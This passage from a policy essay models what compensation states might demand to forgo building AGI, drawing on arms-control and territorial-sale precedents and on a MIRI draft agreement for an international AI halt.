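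Stafford and Trager model a similar exchange for AI. Two states can do research that brings useful discoveries, sometimes causes accidents that hurt both, and may eventually produce "transformative AI", which gives the first state to reach it a lasting advantage. In the deal, the state that is behind stops its research. Each time the leading state makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state cheats, both race from then on.

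In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only if the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind would rather race, because it might win. If the laggard is three behind, the leader has too little to fear and would rather share nothing. Reducing the harm from losing the race does not help. When Stafford and Trager cut that harm to a quarter of its original level, the leader refuses to share however close the laggard is.

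If the leader pays cash and keeps its discoveries, the gap grows and the laggard's threat to race fades, so the leader eventually stops paying. A laggard who foresees this may refuse the deal at the start. If the leader instead makes a single large payment, the laggard can take it and keep racing. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader who cheats, but in some cases in the model only regular cash payments work.

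In this model, the leader still tries to build transformative AI, just as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. The model therefore shows what might persuade a laggard to stop while the leader continues, but not what would persuade the leader to stop. Each discovery in the model is also worth as much as the last, so the deal does not depend on diminishing returns.

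### Whether land has a price

Some states have also sold territory. In 1803 France sold Louisiana, more than 800,000 square miles, to the United States for $15 million. Napoleon had lost an army trying to retake Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, and expected a war with Britain, whose navy could cut him off from Louisiana. Russia sold Alaska in 1867 for $7.2 million, less than 3% of the government's yearly revenue. It was short of money after the Crimean War and feared that Britain would take Alaska in another war.

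Both sellers doubted that they could keep the land, so their q in the formula was low. Both territories were also far from the seller's capital, and nobody consulted the people who lived there.

Denmark has both sold territory and refused to sell it. In 1917 it sold its Caribbean islands to the United States for $25 million in gold, after the American secretary of state had hinted that the United States might otherwise seize them. In 1946 the Truman administration offered $100 million in gold for Greenland, around 3% of Denmark's GDP. The Danish foreign minister, Gustav Rasmussen, said that Denmark owed America much but not the whole island. Denmark kept Greenland, but in 1951 it signed a defence agreement that let American forces use bases there.

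President Trump revived the demand for Greenland in 2025 and at first would not rule out force. Danish and Greenlandic leaders replied that Greenland was not for sale, and in a January 2025 poll, 85% of Greenlanders opposed joining the United States. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries to force a sale, then dropped the threat within days and said he would not use force. Reuters reported that American officials had discussed paying each Greenlander between $10,000 and $100,000. Paying the higher amount to all of Greenland's roughly 57,000 people would cost about $5.7 billion, more than one and a half times its yearly GDP.

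Nobody formally made that offer, so we can't say that Greenlanders refused it. But their leaders objected to selling at all, rather than asking for a better price. They said that Greenlanders alone would decide their future. A government that regards AGI as part of its independence may respond to an offer of money in the same way.

### What later governments ask for

A state that disarms gives up something it may not be able to rebuild, in exchange for promises that others can break. What happened to Libya and Ukraine should therefore make later states ask for more in return.

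In March 2011, days after NATO countries began bombing Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the West had tricked Libya into disarming in order to attack it. When John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, a senior North Korean diplomat angrily rejected the comparison. At the Hanoi summit in 2019, North Korea asked the United States to lift the main UN sanctions of 2016 and 2017 in return for dismantling its Yongbyon nuclear site. Jihee Kim and colleagues estimated that those sanctions were costing North Korea about 15% of its real income. If so, it was asking for several times the value of the reactors it was promised in 1994, which would have been worth about 2% of its income a year.

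Libya's fate explains at most part of that increase. By 2019 North Korea had proven its capability with six nuclear tests, and it was offering to dismantle the site rather than freeze it. A government that wants to keep its weapons also has good reason to cite Libya, whether or not Libya's fate affected its decision.

Libya's example did not keep Iran from accepting limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, though its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had mocked Gaddafi in 2011 for giving up his. Iran's demands changed more clearly after the United States left the 2015 deal. In talks to revive it in 2021 and 2022, Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that no future US president would leave again, which the Biden administration said it could not give.

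Ukraine's demands have changed the most. In 1994 it gave up its nuclear weapons in return for security assurances, a decision that the Kyiv Independent's *30 years ago today, Ukraine traded nuclear arms for security assurances* (2024) says still haunts the country. In December 2024 the Ukrainian foreign ministry cited that agreement, the Budapest Memorandum, when it said that Ukraine would accept no substitute for full NATO membership, which would bind its allies by treaty to defend it.

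Suppose a state will give up a weapon only if its chance of survival rises by at least 4 percentage points, and an ally's promise would add 10 points if kept. If the state thinks the ally is 50% likely to keep the promise, the promise is worth 5 points and the state accepts. If the state lowers that estimate to 20%, the promise is worth only 2 points, and the state will want the other 2 from something that doesn't depend on the ally's word, such as its own weapons or defences.

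## Who could pay, and in what form

In the weapons deals on record, no government received money worth much more than 12% of one year's GDP. A leading power might want almost that much every year to forgo AGI. At γ = 2, a 10% chance of unlimited wealth is worth an extra 11% of present income. For an economy of $30 trillion, close to the $32.1 trillion FocusEconomics forecasts for American GDP in 2026, that is about $3.3 trillion a year for as long as the restraint lasts. If the chance is 50%, the price is $30 trillion a year, the whole of GDP.

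### Whether the world could afford it

Governments do not give each other money on anything like this scale. The main donor countries gave $174.3 billion in development aid in 2025 (OECD, *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025*, 2026), and twelve other donors gave $13.3 billion. World military spending was $2,887 billion (SIPRI, *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge*, 2026). Together these come to about $3.1 trillion, less than the price. The price is 74 times the $44.9 billion that Ukraine received in 2025, the most aid any country has ever received in a year.

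The rest of the world could afford to pay. Kovalenko reports IMF projections for 2026 in *World's largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP*, which put output at $123.6 trillion for the world, $31.8 trillion for the United States and $20.7 trillion for China. All countries except the United States could together raise $3.3 trillion by giving up 3.6% of their output. Suppose that they also have a γ of 2, and that American AGI might cause a disaster that took 90% of their income. Ignoring anything they might gain from American AGI, they would be better off paying to prevent the disaster if they thought its probability was above about 0.4%.

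Every country would be safer after a halt whether or not it had paid, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Paying China on the same terms would bring the total to $5.6 trillion a year, about 8% of the combined output of all other countries.

China could hardly pay the United States without help from other countries. The price would be 16% of China's GDP, ten times its military spending. The United States could also use the money to more than quadruple its military budget of $954 billion, so China could end up funding forces it sees as a threat.

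Many countries would object to paying at all. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which people whose activities endanger others should compensate them for the risk. They recommend it especially where victims can't be compensated afterwards, for instance because they are dead. On this principle, a state that pursues AGI owes everyone else money. If its programme carried a 1% chance of the same disaster, people elsewhere with a γ of 2 would need about 9% more income to make up for the risk, or roughly $8 trillion a year. No institution could collect that from a great power, but other countries could cite the principle as a reason not to pay one.

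### What moves the price

The table starts from a $30 trillion economy with γ = 2, a 10% chance of unlimited wealth and no chance of disaster. Each later row changes one input. Disaster means losing nine-tenths of income.

| Case | Price, share of GDP | Price, trillions of dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 11% | 3.3 |
| 5% chance of success | 5.3% | 1.6 |
| 20% chance of success | 25% | 7.5 |
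| 50% chance of success | 100% | 30 |
| 0.5% chance of disaster | 5.8% | 1.7 |
| 1% chance of disaster | 1.0% | 0.3 |
| Restraint costs 5% of income | 16% | 4.8 |
| Restraint adds 5% to income | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| γ = 1.26 (happiness surveys) | 50% | 15 |
| γ = 1.53 (pooled British estimate) | 22% | 6.6 |
| γ = 3 | 5.4% | 1.6 |

The chance of disaster affects the government's price most. Convincing the government that this chance is 1% instead of zero lowers its price by $3 trillion a year, and above 1.1% it needs no payment. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. A government with γ = 2 that believed this would want no money for restraint, however good it thought its odds of success. At γ = 1.5, the price falls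 to zero when the chance of disaster reaches 4.6%.

But the payers cannot observe what the government believes. A government that privately puts its odds at 5% can claim 20% and ask for almost five times as much. It can also play down the danger in public, and its own experts may believe what it says.

Ordinary growth does not lower the price, because the state would have that growth even if it gambled on AGI and nothing came of it. The price stays at 11% of income, so with growth of 2% a year it would reach about $6 trillion a year after three decades.

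Narrow AI, built for particular tasks such as diagnosing disease, lowers the price only if a state gets more of it through restraint than it would from a failed gamble. This could happen if countries that had stopped racing shared their research. A ban that also stopped useful narrow AI would raise the price by one percentage point of GDP for every percentage point of income the state lost.

### Small states are cheap until the leaders stop

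A country with a GDP of $50 billion and a 0.1% chance of developing AGI alone would want 0.1% of its GDP, or $50 million a year, to give up that chance. Even with logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, a 0.1% chance of becoming a million times richer is worth only 1.4% of income, or $700 million a year for the same country. If every country except the United States and China had a 0.1% chance and a γ of 2, paying all of them would cost about $71 billion a year, less than half of present development aid.

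But their odds would improve if the leaders stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last around six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did not make others stop, they think the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Suppose the leaders' stopping raised the chance of success from 0.1% to 10% for a country with an economy the size of Germany's, $5.3 trillion. Its price would rise from about $5 billion a year to almost $590 billion.

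Payments could also encourage the programmes they are meant to prevent. A government that had never planned to build AGI could start a modest effort, improve its apparent odds of success and ask for compensation. Restricting the supply of AI chips avoids this by keeping those odds low. Banning chip sales to a small state while giving it access to useful AI services could cost far less than buying out a programme that had already made progress.

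### Paying in something other than money

Cash has diminishing returns for the recipient, just as the AGI prize does. At γ = 2, the first $30 trillion a year would take the state halfway to its ceiling, and the next $30 trillion only another sixth of the way. The money would also be awkward to use, because a country can spend foreign money abroad only by importing more than it exports, and an extra $3.3 trillion of imports a year would hurt many of its own manufacturers.

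A rival's verified restraint could be worth more. If losing the race would also cost a state nine-tenths of its income, the risk of defeat lowers the payment it would need to stop, just as the risk of disaster does. At γ = 2 and a 10% chance of success, it would need no payment if it put the combined chance of disaster and defeat above 1.1% and trusted its rival to stop. The rival might also gain from stopping, in which case each state's restraint would serve as compensation for the other's, and both would be better off. But this works only between states that fear each other, because a leading state that feels sure of winning gains little from its rival's promise to stop.

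Security guarantees are most useful to states that cannot defend themselves. The United States and China would not rely on anyone else's guarantee, but each could limit weapons that threaten the other's ability to retaliate. The United States and the Soviet Union restricted their missile defences in this way under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Forethought cites the treaty as an example of keeping both sides vulnerable so that neither gains by breaking an agreement. Similar limits might appeal to China if it doubts that its forces would survive an attack.

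Medical advances could provide some of the benefits expected from AGI. In Jones's model, longer lives justified far more risk than extra consumption did. At his value of $250,000 for a year of life, one more year for each of about 340 million Americans would be worth $85 trillion, as much as 25 years of the cash payment. New treatments would also help the countries that paid for the research, so they would recover some of their money. But nobody can promise what research will find, and a government that expected AGI to end ageing would see one extra year as a small part of what it had given up.

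A share of later AI wealth could bring the goods that today's money cannot buy. Suppose states agree to halt until researchers know how to build AGI safely, and then to share the results. At γ = 2, becoming a hundred times richer provides 99% of the value of unlimited wealth. A state that thinks the agreement has a 10.1% chance of making it a hundred times richer would therefore value it as much as its 10% chance of unlimited wealth from gambling now. It would want better odds if it minded the wait, as an ageing ruler probably would.

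Such a share could be far more generous than anything the world can afford today. In 2026, 5% of world output would give everyone about $750 a year. The figure is $40,000 in the example by Bostrom and colleagues, where output has grown 50 to 75 times. Nobody can pay the larger sum until AGI exists, so a permanent ban would rule it out. Such an offer therefore suits a temporary halt, and it gives every party a reason to want the halt to end.

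### Giving up the option before the money arrives

A state that forgoes AGI may quickly lose its chance of success as its engineers leave and its chips go to other uses, but the payments would have to continue for decades. If its chance of success fell from 10% to 1% after a few years of restraint, its price would fall from $3.3 trillion to $0.3 trillion a year. The payers could then cut their payments to the lower figure, and the state would do no better by refusing.

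A government that foresees this will want to be paid up front. At an interest rate of 3%, $3.3 trillion a year forever is worth $111 trillion today, about 90% of a year's world output. If the government accepts yearly payments but sees a 5% chance each year that they will stop permanently, it will want about $9 trillion a year, or more if it is risk-averse.

Such a fear would be reasonable. The OECD reports that 26 of its 34 donors cut their aid in 2025. The United States cut its aid by 57%, the largest annual cut by any donor on record. Aid is easier to cut than a treaty payment, but legislatures would usually have to approve both.

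The payers, in turn, have to worry that a state that can easily restart might take the money for several years, keep its laboratories ready and then threaten to resume unless it gets more. Destroying its ability to restart would remove that threat but leave the state dependent on the payers. The state is safer if it keeps the ability, but then everyone is closer to a new race.

Forethought considers how great powers might keep a promise to share later AI wealth. Once one side is confident it could take nearly everything, reputational damage and the threat of sanctions will not deter it. One remedy is for both sides to grow at the same pace, so that neither can break away in a single step and each can punish small violations. This requires each to see what the other is doing, which is difficult if the decisive technology is easy to develop in secret.

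Another remedy is to agree for a limited time and then renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know what the continent's resources would be worth to them. But under an AGI agreement, both sides might race to be in the stronger position when the term ended, and it could break down before then.

Forethought also suggests AI systems that would automatically punish violations, or a jointly built force under AI control. Both might need more advanced AI than a halt would allow. States could use them to protect a bargain made during the development of AGI, but probably not to protect payments for not developing AGI.

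Mutual restraint suffers less from this problem because both sides hold back at the same time. If one restarts, the other can too, provided it notices soon enough and has kept a similar ability to restart. Neither has to trust that a foreign parliament will still be approving payments in 20 years.

### An agreement without payments to states

The most detailed proposal for a halt is a draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. It relies on mutual restraint instead of compensation. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence by halting AI progress before it produces AGI that could automate AI research. The United States and China would lead the agreement and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council.

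The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, slightly less than some leading models of August 2025 had used. It also restricts research that would make general AI more capable. States would have to put under international monitoring any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. The draft includes no cash payments to governments for those losses, and its main inducement to join is access to chips. Members could own and make AI chips under supervision, while other countries couldn't buy them. Non-members might still rent computing power from members, though the agreement could bar that too.

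Members could keep using existing AI models. The draft agreement also encourages narrow AI for uses such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis, and lets officials approve some larger training runs for safe purposes. These provisions reduce what members would give up and preserve one way of helping people live longer. In an early stage of one possible path to the agreement, states would pool resources so that countries could benefit from AI without each paying for a complete programme.

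For states that remain unwilling, Scher and colleagues propose sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. In the formula for weapons deals, these threats raise the expected punishment and the chip controls lower the chance of success, so both reduce the payment a state would need. These measures could work on a middle-sized country but would be much harder to use against the United States or China, which would do most of the enforcing and could each veto the Council's decisions.

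The draft allows for payments to people and companies. Governments could buy chips from their owners or subsidise electricity for owners who moved their chips to monitored sites. Scher and colleagues also cite an international centre, established in 1994, that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. Paying each $1 million a year to do other work would cost about $5 billion a year, a tiny fraction of the price for a leading state. The payments might reduce opposition to the agreement at home, but they would not make up for what the researchers' government had lost.

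A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This would make it harder for a state to join, collect the benefits and then race. But a government unhappy with how others had treated it also could not simply take back what it had given up. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

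The restrictions would last until conditions were safe enough, possibly for decades, and might end with a development project under global monitoring. None of the draft's fifteen articles sets out how states would divide the resulting wealth. Such a rule could make the agreement more attractive to a government that wants AGI's benefits but can wait for them.

For the two leading powers, the main reason to join is therefore the danger of continuing. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should persuade both powers, and the calculation at γ = 2 supports this. But they also judged that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. A government that puts the chance of disaster near zero and expects to win the race safely would still want trillions of dollars a year, or something of equal value, to join, and the draft offers little of either.
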